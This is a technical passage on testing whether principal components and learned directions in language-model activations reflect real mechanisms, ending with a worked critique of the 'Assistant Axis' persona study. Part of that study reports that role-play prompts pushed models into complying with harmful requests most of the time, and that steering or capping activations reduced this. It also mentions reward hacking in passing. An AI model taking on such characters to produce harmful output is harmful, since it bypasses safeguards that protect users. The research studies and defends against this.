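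Agreement between different methods is somewhat better evidence than agreement between runs of one method. Liu and Han found that many ICA components lie close to directions in public SAEs, while others had no close match to any single SAE feature. The SAE directions also had clearly higher kurtosis than random ones, although they weren't trained for high kurtosis. But both methods favor directions whose scores are rarely large, so some of the agreement comes from this shared criterion. Finding the same directions with a method that uses a different criterion would be stronger evidence.

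### Regions with their own axes

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, gave up the search for one set of directions that works everywhere. They used a mixture of factor analysers, which divides activation space into regions. In region k, it describes an activation as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise,

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are a few local directions and z holds the Gaussian scores along them. A region works like a small PCA with its own mean, and the method learns all the regions together. Shafran and colleagues trained such mixtures on 100 million activations each from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten local directions in each.

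One region in Llama covered film and book genres. Moving an activation towards the region's centre promoted words such as "thriller" and "sitcom", and the local directions promoted narrower groups, such as fantasy or detective stories. Another region covered the word "National" in names, with local directions for sports leagues and for committees. A direction may therefore mean different things in different parts of the space, which fits the finding that truth directions in LLaMA-2 depended on whether a statement contained "not".

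The researcher again chooses the number of regions, and this choice affects what the regions contain. In Gemma, more regions meant a larger share of narrow ones, often tied to a single word. In Llama, most regions stayed broad even when there were 32,000. Large themes also extended over several regions. Of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. The theme "emotions", for example, covered neighbouring regions for happiness, surprise and other emotions. A single region, like a single SAE feature, therefore does not necessarily correspond to one of the model's concepts.

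Shafran and colleagues report that 96% of their decomposition, weighted by the size of each part, was interpretable in context, compared with 29% for SAEs. The two methods faced different tests, which favoured theirs. Their decomposition has only two parts, a centre and a local offset, and annotators judged the offset by whether similar activations shared a concept. Each of an SAE's many features had to match a description written beforehand. The difference is large enough that some of it is probably real.

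The scores within a region are assumed to be Gaussian, so by Anderson and Rubin's result, replacing Wₖ with WₖQ for any rotation Q leaves the fit unchanged. Shafran and colleagues point this out and treat the local subspace as the meaningful object.

They nevertheless labelled the local directions one at a time, by reading the texts at each end. Their annotators, both people and a language model, could answer that there was no pattern but rarely did, even though the training did not favour those axes over any others in the same subspace. Readable labels are therefore weak evidence that a method has found the model's own variables, whether the directions come from varimax, ICA or a dictionary. A fairer test would mix in randomly rotated axes from the same subspace, hide which are which, and check whether the chosen ones are easier to name.

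## Testing a direction by intervening on it

To find out whether later layers use a direction, researchers change the activation along it while the model runs and see how the output changes. Anyone with the model's weights can repeat this experiment thousands of times on the same inputs, whereas climatologists can't do this to the real atmosphere.

### Steering, ablation and interchange

Let h be an activation, μ the average activation and d a direction of length one. Steering adds a multiple s of the direction:

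h + s d.

It tests sufficiency, which means whether a push along d is enough to produce a behaviour. Ablation replaces the score along d with its average and leaves everything perpendicular to d alone:

h − [(h − μ)·d] d.

It tests necessity, or whether the behaviour survives without the information along d. An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. If the source has activation h*, the base receives the source's score:

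h + [(h* − h)·d] d.

If d carries a particular variable, the model should now answer as if the base input had the source's value of that variable. This predicts a specific answer, which for some questions is the same as before the intervention.

Steering and ablation results have more alternative explanations. Steering can succeed by pushing activations to values that ordinary text never produces. Ablation can succeed by damaging the model generally, and it can fail because the same information is also stored along other directions or because later parts of the model compensate.

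The French and formal features, whose directions are 53° apart, illustrate how the three tests apply to a mixed component. If each feature has strength 2 when active, informal English is at (0, 0), informal French at (2, 0), formal English at (1.2, 1.6) and formal French at (3.2, 1.6). The first principal component lies along (2, 1) and mixes the two features equally.

Steering informal English along this component adds equal amounts of French and formality, but a researcher who measured only the language of the output would call this a success. Ablating the component doesn't change informal French, because its score already equals the average, so the researcher might conclude that the model can write French without the component. An interchange from informal French into informal English should give (2, 0) but gives (1.6, 0.8), which is half-strength French plus half-strength formality. Researchers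 can detect the mixture if they check for unwanted formality.

Interchange can also reject a correct direction. If we swap scores along the true French direction, (1, 0), from formal English into informal English, the base moves to (1.2, 0), 60% of the way to French, although neither text is French. This happens because the formal feature overlaps with the French direction, so the swap transfers some formality, which then counts as French. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that the usual measure of interchange success assumes that different variables occupy separate parts of the activations, which may not be true in real networks.

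### Switching a model's language

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tested PCA directions in seven models from four families, with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each pair of languages, Srivastav recorded the last token's activation on 10,000 or 20,000 pairs of translated sentences, ran PCA at each layer and kept 150 components. The "language axis" was the component that best separated the two languages, measured by the gap between their averages relative to the spread within each language. It was not necessarily the first component, and choosing it required labelled data.

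The gap was also the unit of steering strength, so a strength of 1 moves an average English activation to the Chinese average along the axis. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering English prompts at layer 18 with a strength of 5 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. On Chinese prompts, steering towards English reduced the Chinese share from 89.0% to 0.1%, while a random vector reduced it only to 86.6%.

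A strength of 5 is far beyond the normal difference between the languages, so the weaker pushes are better evidence. At layer 18, a strength of 2 turned Chinese output almost entirely into English. At layer 20, a strength of 1 turned Spanish output entirely into Chinese with little repetition.

The effect held across all four families. Srivastav swept every layer of four larger models, and in each one, steering achieved complete control in both directions between English and Chinese for at least one combination of layer and strength. This is a lenient standard because there were many combinations to choose from. Over whole sweeps of six models, steering produced the right language without heavy repetition in 7% to 29% of outputs towards Chinese and about 35% to 83% towards English. The best layer also varied. In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23,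 but steering to Spanish worked in layers 5 to 7 as well as 17 to 21.

Ablation gave more mixed results. When Srivastav removed the axis from Qwen's early or middle layers, Chinese prompts still got mostly Chinese answers. The Chinese share dropped sharply, to 17.6%, only with ablation at the final layer. Srivastav concludes that the axis is a useful part of a broader representation of language. An effect at the final layer is also the least informative, because that layer's activations feed almost directly into the choice of the next token, so an axis there may only separate Chinese tokens from English ones.

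Ablation set the score to the average of the two languages, but the model then wrote mostly English instead of an even mixture. Some larger Qwen models also drifted substantially towards English after random pushes. Almost any disturbance may make these models write more English, so a researcher who wants to show that a direction means "English" has to show that pushing along it has a much larger effect than a random push.

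A random direction is too weak a control for ablation. In the 2,048 dimensions of Qwen 3.5-2B, a random direction has on average 1/2,048 of the variance. Removing a component with 10% of the variance changes the activation about 14 times as much as removing a random direction, so it may do more damage regardless of what the component represents. A fairer control removes another component, or a mixture of components, with similar variance. If a massive-activation component has nearly all the variance, no such control exists, so the researcher has to compare its removal with random changes of the same length.

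Side effects need their own measurements. Srivastav gave Qwen 3.5-2B 200 school science questions in English and steered it towards Chinese.

| Condition | Correct answers | Valid answers | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 92.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Prompt asks for Chinese | 85.5% | 99% | 70.5% |
| Moderate steering | 80.5% | 87% | 98% |
| Strong steering | 0% | 0% | 100% |

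Strong steering would be the best condition if we judged only by language. With moderate steering, much of the lost accuracy came from answers in the wrong format. Of the 174 valid answers, 92.5% were correct, although the questions that received valid answers may have been easier. Moderate steering thus changed the language while leaving most of the model's knowledge usable, as we would expect of a direction for language.

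### Staying within the normal range

Even a small, successful intervention can produce activations that the model would never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three common kinds of intervention: moving along the difference between two averages, changing the directions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and swapping scores along learned directions. It compared the altered activations with natural ones using Earth Mover's Distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another. The altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other, even when the model behaved as intended.

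*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a useful control for the possibility that an intervention changes the output only by disrupting the model in general. In Gemma 3, patching the activation at one token position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence. Patching at the next position restored none, although activations at the two positions were equally close to normal before the patch. General disruption would probably have had an effect at both positions.

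That comparison is more convincing than how close the altered activations were to the originals. Their cosine similarity was above 0.99, but activations from different trials usually had a similarity of at least 0.997 with each other. When all activations point in nearly the same direction, even a quite unnatural patch can have a similarity above 0.99 with the original.

### Swapping variables between inputs

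The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) uses interchange interventions to compare methods for finding variables in a model. For each pair of inputs, a proposed algorithm predicts the answer after the intervention, and the score is the percentage of pairs for which the model gives that answer. The score includes only inputs that the model answers correctly without intervention.

One set of tests uses facts about cities. If we replace Paris's continent with Tokyo's in the model's activations, the model should place Paris in Asia but still say that its people speak French. Half the tests require a changed answer and half an unchanged one, so an intervention with no effect would score about 50%. The variable is the position of the right answer in the multiple-choice tests and the carried 1 in the addition tests.

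The benchmark compares several ways of dividing up an activation. Masking starts from a fixed list of units, which may be single coordinates ("neurons"), principal components or SAE directions, and learns which to swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions themselves. It starts with random perpendicular directions, swaps the scores along them between pairs of inputs, and compares the model's answers with the predicted ones. It then repeatedly adjusts the directions by gradient descent to bring the answers closer to the predictions. DAS doesn't use variance to choose directions, so it can find low-variance features that PCA would rank low, but the researcher has to propose the variable first.

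Shafran and colleagues later tested their mixture of factor analysers on some of the same tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition whose entrants also used some of these tasks. The table gives each method's scores, in per cent, at its best layer in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Variable | Whole activation | Neurons | Principal components | SAE directions | Mixture | DAS | Best competition entry |
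|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 62 | 80 | 74 | 72 | 82 | 83 | 89 |
| City's country | 53 | 59 | 54 | 57 | 63 | 64 | 79 |
| City's language | 57 | 64 | 57 | 57 | 67 | 70 | 79 |
| Answer position, colour questions | 68 | 73 | 74 | 65 | 71 | 91 | 94 |
| Answer position, science questions | 72 | 82 | 83 | 67 | – | 84 | – |
| Carried one | 45 | 58 | 56 | 55 | – | 65 | 65 |

The mixture and competition scores come from separate evaluations, so differences of a point or two mean little.

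Principal components did no better overall than plain neurons. On a city's country, they scored 54%, barely above the score for doing nothing. The mask could have selected one component or many, so no single component is likely to score much higher, unless the mask's training missed it.

Averaged over all layers, principal components did worst on the colour questions, scoring 53% for the answer's position in Llama, compared with 66% for neurons. *MIB* attributes this to the small training set of about 100 examples. PCA on 100 activations returns at most 99 components, so most of Llama's 4,096 dimensions were unavailable to the mask. On the science questions, which had over 2,000 training examples, principal components and neurons scored about the same.

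No method convincingly found the carried 1. *MIB* describes the results for Gemma 2 2B as no better than chance and those for Llama as faint signs of success. The models may add without carrying, or they may store the carry in a way that no set of directions can capture.

Shafran and colleagues' results suggest that different variables take different geometric forms. When they restricted the mask to the centres of the regions in Gemma, the scores for cities hardly changed, but the score for answer position fell from 80% to 39%. Gemma seems to represent a city's continent largely by the region the activation falls in, and an answer's position by variation within a region.

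### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

One team produced both competition entries by adding non-linear functions to DAS during training. Arad and colleagues welcomed the higher scores but asked for more controls, because a flexible method may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model.

In ordinary DAS, we rotate the activation, swap some of the new coordinates and rotate back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rotation with an arbitrary reversible function and proves that, under fairly weak conditions, such a function can match any network to any algorithm. The conditions include that different inputs leave different activations and that some activation can produce each possible output. A flexible enough function can, in effect, identify the two inputs from their activations and produce an activation that leads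 to the predicted answer.

Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on a task in which a model reads that Mary and John went to the shop and that John gave a drink to someone, and should continue with "Mary". Language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, reached 100% interchange accuracy. As training went on, simpler functions were enough, so we may learn something about the model from how complex the function has to be. But they found no principled way to decide how complex a function to allow.

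Restricting the search to straight directions avoids this result but requires assuming that the model stores its variables along such directions. The result also suggests giving less weight to a successful swap the more the direction was fitted to produce it. Training adjusts the 4,096 numbers in a DAS direction in Llama to make the swap work. A principal component is fixed before anyone looks at the outputs, so a successful swap along it is harder to attribute to fitting. This advantage shrinks if the researcher picks the best result from 150 components, 24 layers and several strengths, unless the final test uses new inputs.

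### A swap that works for the wrong reason

Straight directions can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a tiny network that copies its input. The network turns a number x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second, which is x. The first hidden number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, but changing it would change the output. The third carries the input to the output.

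If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Replacing the third number in the base activation with the one from the source gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, which is the correct output.

Suppose we now swap scores along the diagonal of the first two numbers, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source's score is higher by 4/√2, so the swap adds 2 to both numbers. The hidden activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap succeeds completely, even though the direction has no component along the third number. The second number is 0 for every input, but the swap has moved the base's first two numbers from (1, 0) to (3, 2). The information about the source came from the first number, but the output changed because the swap made the second number nonzero.

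Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task, where the model must represent whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to look for one direction that carries this variable in the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from zero) and another inside that layer's MLP. The MLP expands the activation to 3,072 numbers and then maps them back to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions inside it cannot affect anything after it.

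Each swap was meant to make the model switch to the wrong name. The table shows how often it did, and what percentage of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, the swap removed. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it favors the wrong name on average.

| What was swapped | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
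| DAS direction in the MLP | 47% | 4% |
| The same, without the part that has no effect | 14% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 124% | 55% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
| The same, without the part that the relevant heads cannot read | 128% | 63% |

If part of a direction has no effect on the model's output, removing that part should make no difference. For the MLP direction, removing it eliminated most of the intervention's effect, as would happen if that part had been supplying information to a normally inactive direction. Swapping the whole MLP activation didn't produce the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues could also use DAS to find an effective direction, even a stronger one, after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

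Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the deletion check to the copying network's third number, which is plainly the correct direction. After they deleted the part with no effect, the swap produced 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject a correct direction.

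This depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. If we restore it to length one, as swapping along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again. The diagonal then also gives 5, because this network's output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and that direction remains in both cases. So the check can't distinguish the correct direction from the misleading one in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, since rotating the hidden numbers swaps the roles of the two directions. The case for an illusion therefore depends on GPT-2, where the MLP and the residual stream are separate parts of the model.

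Wu and colleagues' simpler objection to the GPT-2 result was that a swap that changes 4% of the answers has failed, so it gave no reason to believe in the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues had argued that removing half of the preference matters for a single component, because three such components together could change the answer. They also reported misleading directions for facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and those swaps did change the answers. Wu and colleagues replied that each of those directions came from a single pair of facts, and that DAS needs many training examples and a test on new ones.

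The two groups agree more than they appear to in their exchange. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2, they got 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Their standards would have excluded the weak cases, but the copying network still shows that intervening along a direction the normal computation does not use can score perfectly on new inputs.

Principal components are safer in this respect, because every component with a positive eigenvalue is perpendicular to any direction along which the data don't vary. Swapping scores along such a component therefore can't change a part of the activation that is constant in the data. The copying network has only one such component, (1, 0, 1)/√2, and swapping scores along it turns (1, 0, 1) into (5, 0, 5), which is exactly the source's activation. But a successful swap doesn't show that the model uses everything in the component,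 since half of this component's squared length comes from the first number, which has no effect on the output.

Swapping the score on one component can also create a combination of scores that never occurs. Suppose the months lie on a circle of radius 1, with the base at (0, 1) and the source at (1, 0). Swapping only the first score moves the base to (1, 1), where there is no month. We would have to swap both scores to reach the source month.

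### When to call a component a mechanism

The strongest single result would be a successful interchange on new inputs. Swapping the component's score between inputs should change the answers that depend on the named variable to their predicted values and leave other answers unchanged. The altered activations should resemble natural ones, and swaps along control directions that change the activation by the same amount should not produce this effect. Ablating the component should also impair the behaviour. If it doesn't, the researcher should be able to show what compensates for the loss.

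Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, came fairly close to this with groups of SAE directions in Gemma 2 2B. When they asked the model for the capital of China, removed the group for China and strengthened the group for Nigeria, it answered "Abuja". General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce that answer. Replacing one country with another worked in 96% of cases, and replacing both the country and the question worked in 90%. Removing a group often left performance on other tasks intact. Replacing one verb with another worked in only 48% of cases.

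Tracing which parts of the model write to the direction and which read from it also provides evidence about the model's normal computation, which an intervention alone cannot provide. Makelov and colleagues traced their residual-stream direction to the attention heads that write it. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that the name-copying heads are most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

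A claim about one component also requires comparing it with other directions in the same subspace. If a direction 45° away in the plane of the first two components works equally well, the evidence supports a claim about the plane but not about the component. Srivastav's language axis has not been tested this way or with an interchange test, and removing it before the final layer had little effect. The axis can be used to change a model's language reliably, but it is too early to call it the mechanism the model uses to choose one.

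## A worked case: the first principal component of persona space

Companies train chat models to answer as one character, a helpful AI assistant, but the models can play many others. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used PCA to map how a model's activations change from character to character. The first component seemed to measure how closely a character resembled the Assistant. They steered models with this component and with a direction they had built to capture the contrast between the Assistant and other characters, so this is a good case for examining how well a component's name describes its role in the model.

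### Building the space

The researchers studied the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up a list of 275 roles, from consultant and teenager to ghost and hive. Each role had five system prompts, which are instructions a model reads before the conversation starts. Each model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role.

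Another language model judged whether each response played the role fully, played it while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it. The researchers discarded the responses that did not play the role. For each role, they averaged the activations at a middle layer separately for the other two kinds, so one role could produce two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". After dropping roles with too few usable responses, they ran PCA on the remaining 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

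The first component had evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. Lu and colleagues then averaged each model's activations while it answered the questions as itself. On a scale from 0 for the lowest-scoring role to 1 for the highest, this default Assistant was 0.03 from an end of the first component. On the next nine components, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. The Assistant's position on the first component supports the name, because the PCA used only the role vectors and not the Assistant's own activations.

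The researchers plotted the eigenvalues but didn't list their values. They reported that explaining 70% of the variance among roles took four components in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component must explain at least the average share of these components, which is 17.5% in Gemma, 8.8% in Qwen and 3.7% in Llama, though it could explain much more.

The components of persona space together accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance across 18,777 ordinary chat responses, depending on the model. If that includes every component, the same number of random directions would account for 5% to 10%. Persona is therefore a real part of how responses differ, but most of the variance lies outside persona space.

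### How well the components recur

To compare models, the researchers correlated the roles' positions on each component.

| Component | Apparent contrast | Qwen with Llama | Gemma with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fantastical or Assistant-like | Above 0.92 | Above 0.92 |
| Second | Collective or individual in Qwen and Llama, informal or systematic in Gemma | 0.89 | Below 0.61 |
| Third | Different in each model | 0.56 | Near zero |

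Close eigenvalues could explain some of the disagreement, because small differences between models would then rotate the components a lot. But if the second and third components of two models spanned the same plane and differed only by a rotation within it, their correlations would be roughly equal. For Qwen and Llama they are 0.89 and 0.56, so either later components are also involved or the models arrange these roles differently.

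We cannot apply North's sampling rule directly without the eigenvalues, but we can calculate how far apart they would need to be. If the 275 roles were independent draws, each eigenvalue would have a standard error of about 8.5%, and the error bars of two eigenvalues would overlap unless one eigenvalue was at least 19% larger than the other. In Hollowell's emotion data, the second and third components explained 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance, so the second was about 15% larger. If the second and third persona components had a similar gap, sampling error with 275 roles would typically rotate each of them by about 24°, so a new list of roles could easily produce second and third components that we would name differently.

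Lu and colleagues also ran PCA on the base version of Gemma, which has had no chat training. Its first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat version, and they concluded that the components probably existed before chat training. However, they ran both models on the same text, which the chat model had written, so this test can't show whether the similarity comes from the models or from the text.

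### What the list of roles built in

Including vectors from partial role-play may have made the first component larger. At most 275 vectors per model can come from full role-play, so at least 188 of Qwen's 463 vectors (41%) came from responses in which the model still identified as an AI. The share is at least 39% in Gemma and 27% in Llama. Because common features have more variance than equally strong rare ones, any direction for "I am an AI" had a good chance of ranking high. Running PCA on only the fully played roles would show how much this matters.

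A second analysis suggests that the division between full and partial role-play doesn't explain everything. The researchers replaced the roles with 240 character traits. For each trait, they took the activations of a model told to show it and subtracted those of a model told to avoid it. The resulting vectors have no division between full and partial role-play. Their first component ran from traits such as calm and conscientious to traits such as flippant and impulsive, and it correlated above 0.81 between models. This component also looks like the Assistant, although it could equally be called desirability.

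Other lists produce different first components. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), PCA on 385 trait vectors gave a first component for intellect and competence, which explained 37% of the variance, and a second for warmth, which explained 22%. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) studies smaller Llama and Qwen models. Its first component, labeled "behavioral constraint", ran from a persona that refuses requests to a frustrated one.

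*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) deliberately uses this dependence. It applies Lu and colleagues' recipe to roles chosen for being deceptive or honest, and tests whether the first component can detect deception. Demir, in a short project for an AI safety course, used general roles such as assistant and pirate and again found the Assistant-like roles at one end, this time in the scores of sparse-autoencoder features. The Assistant contrast seems to recur when the list of personas includes a broad range of characters, but there is no reason to expect it from every list.

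Further training can change the space as well. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measures the effective number of directions among persona vectors as

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

which equals k if k directions share the variance equally. In Qwen3 this number fell after fine-tuning on a narrow task, especially near the output. Someone who uses a component to monitor a model would need to check it again after each round of training.

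### A direction built for the purpose

For most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a contrast vector instead of the first component. They computed it by subtracting the average activation of the fully played roles from the default Assistant's activation, and called it the Assistant Axis. They chose it because the first component may not have the same meaning in every model. For example, in Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the three main models, the default Assistant did not lie at an end of the first component, and steering with that component gave ambiguous results.

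In the three main models, the cosine similarity between the contrast vector and the first component was above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer. Two random directions in Qwen's 5,120 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.01, so chance doesn't explain the match. But at a similarity of 0.71, the two directions are still about 45° apart, and about half of the contrast vector's squared length is perpendicular to the first component.

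Subtracting the mean is one likely source of the difference. Suppose that every role-playing prompt adds the same vector r to the activations, and that the default Assistant lacks it. PCA on the roles removes r when it subtracts their average, so the first component describes only how the roles differ from each other. The contrast vector keeps r, because r is part of what separates the roles from the default.

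Later accounts often treat the two directions as one. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, calls the leading component the Assistant Axis in its summary of the study, and the philosophy paper *Where is the Mind?* (2026) does the same. The January abstract of *The Assistant Axis* also called the axis the leading component of persona space. The later abstract, for the ICML machine-learning conference, claims only that such an axis exists in activation space, which fits the evidence better.

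### Steering and capping

To test the contrast vector, the researchers chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked the models questions like "Who are you?" Without steering, the models typically took on the role but still identified as an AI. Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to adopt a new identity. Qwen often claimed to be a human with a birthplace and years of experience, while Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters. With stronger steering, the models tended to write mystical, theatrical prose.

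They also tested prompts that ask a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. These prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without a character. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful responses, and steering away increased them slightly.

The first component had similar effects on both tests, but the two directions were not interchangeable. In Qwen, steering with the first component produced invented human lives more often than mystical characters, compared with the contrast vector. In the base version of Gemma, steering towards the Assistant with the contrast vector made the model more likely to describe its purpose in terms of supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant. The first component produced a sharper rise in professional occupations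 and fewer in mental health. (The base model wrote these texts itself, so they are better evidence than its PCA that the direction had a meaning before chat training.)

Constant steering changes every response, so Lu and colleagues developed a milder intervention called activation capping. If v is the contrast vector scaled to length one and τ is a threshold, capping replaces the activation h with

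h − min(v·h − τ, 0) v.

With a threshold of 5, the method adds 2v to an activation with a score of 3, which raises its score to 5, and leaves an activation with a score of 8 unchanged. The "cap" is therefore a lower limit on the score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which reuses the method, calls this a floor and uses "cap" only for an upper limit.

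The researchers calibrated the threshold on 912,000 responses and chose the 25th percentile. They seem to count percentiles from the Assistant end, since they describe the 1st percentile as stricter. The default Assistant's average score was close to the threshold, so the cap probably raises the scores of many ordinary tokens slightly.

Capping eight layers of Qwen or 16 layers of Llama reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's summary), with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by trying many combinations on these tests, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new prompts. Even after a 60% reduction, at least a quarter of the character prompts would still produce harmful responses, far more than prompts without a character do.

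In both models, capping along the first component reduced harmful responses less than capping along the other direction did. This is the clearest practical difference between the two directions, and it conflicts with the paper's main text, which describes them as equally effective for interventions.

In simulated conversations, scores on the contrast vector also stayed in the Assistant's range when the user wanted help with code, and fell when the user described emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. The first component showed a similar pattern. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in the next response's score, but only about 10% of the variance in how much the score changed from the previous response. A low score may therefore mostly reflect the kind of answer the latest message calls for, rather than a lasting change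 in the model.

The score may partly measure style. Requests for a particular authorial voice lowered it, and strong steering produced poetic prose. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes sparse-autoencoder features for narrative that move a model from the Assistant towards role-play. Some of the same machinery may therefore separate the Assistant from both roles and stories. That study uses its own version of the axis only as a measuring scale, "not as a canonical or unique" direction.

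A low score also does not mean that a character is harmful. Scores after a role-playing turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn, which leaves at least 73% of the variance unexplained. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

### The axis in 31 languages

All of these experiments were in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, built a separate contrast vector for each of 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B, using translations of 30 roles and 50 questions. This smaller set was enough in English, where their vector had a similarity of 0.964 to the published one.

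| Compared with the English vector | Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| A second English run | 0.969 | 14° |
| Spanish, the closest language | 0.911 | 24° |
| Chinese | 0.621 | 52° |
| Swahili, the most distant language | 0.378 | 68° |

Sampling error explains little of this. Two runs in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886, so if English and Swahili shared one true direction, noise would reduce their similarity only to about √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93. Similarity to English was generally higher for languages with more text on the web (rank correlation 0.77). Differences in how the model splits languages into tokens accounted for part of this relationship. Chinese was an exception, and Yoo and colleagues speculate that the model's Chinese Assistant puts more weight on following rules.

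The default Assistant's score along the English vector was above the threshold calibrated in English when the model was working in English, but below it in all 30 other languages. A cap with that threshold would therefore alter the model's normal state in those 30 languages, and would tend to alter it most in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not test how this would affect the model's answers.

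They did test steering, on translated harmful requests in nine languages. Without steering, the model gave clear help with 51.1% of them. The strongest steering towards the Assistant reduced this to 22.9%. When they steered away from the Assistant, the languages' own vectors produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than the English vector. Steering towards the Assistant also gave small differences, only one of which was statistically significant.

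Directions that are far apart can have such similar effects if they share the part that affects the output. For example, (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6) are 50° apart, but moving an activation the same distance along either one has the same effect on any output that depends only on the first coordinate. The same may be true of the first component and the contrast vector in English.

Yoo and colleagues also estimated which words each vector makes the model more likely to produce. In most languages, these were words such as "assistance" and "recommendations" at the Assistant end and Chinese literary words such as "eternal" at the other. This is further evidence that the axis mixes the Assistant's character with a plain, advisory style of writing.

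### Which claims hold

| Component | Good summary of the roles | Recurs | Varies independently | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Better than any other single direction | Across the three main models, with the same roles | Not shown | Steering changes behaviour, but this is not enough |
| Second | Only together with others | In Qwen and Llama | Not shown | No evidence |
| Third | Only together with others | Weakly, in Qwen and Llama | Not shown | No evidence |

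PCA makes the component scores uncorrelated across the role vectors, but they may well be correlated in ordinary chat, where the mix of characters is different. Even across the roles, the scores may depend on each other without being correlated. For example, if hives and swarms are far from the Assistant, a role close to the Assistant could have only a limited range of scores on the collective–individual component.

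Steering along the contrast vector works at least as well as steering along the first component, even though the two directions may be as much as 45° apart. The results therefore support a mechanistic claim about something the two directions share, but give no reason to single out the first component. Lu and colleagues say that interpreting the other components rigorously would require steering experiments and quantitative tests.

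An interchange test would be more informative for the first component. Suppose a model is playing a ghost, and we replace its score on the first component with the score from a session in which it answers as itself. If the component encodes the Assistant's identity, the model should now say it is an AI when asked, but still be able to tell a ghost story in flowery prose. If it still claims to be a ghost but writes in businesslike prose, the component encodes style instead.

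## Null models and a procedure for interpreting components

PCA on 275 roles returns a first component whether or not the model contains anything like an Assistant. Researchers therefore need a null model, which describes the data as it would be without the claimed mechanism. They generate data from the null model, run the same PCA and check whether the original component is larger than the one from the generated data.

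### Pure noise

The simplest null model is noise with no structure at all. The psychologist John Horn proposed it in 1965 under the name parallel analysis, and Rudolph Preisendorfer later introduced a version to climatology as Rule N. It works as follows:

1. Scale every variable to variance 1, and fill a table of the same size with independent random numbers.
2. Run PCA on the random table and sort its eigenvalues.
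3. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
4. Keep the k-th observed component if its eigenvalue is larger than the k-th eigenvalue of 95% of the random tables.

Horn used the average random eigenvalue instead of the 95% level.

If 20 variables contain only noise and the true eigenvalues are all 1, the largest eigenvalue estimated from 100 independent observations is about 2 on average. A first component with an eigenvalue of 1.7 would therefore not be evidence of structure, even though it explains 8.5% of the variance, compared with 5% for an average component.

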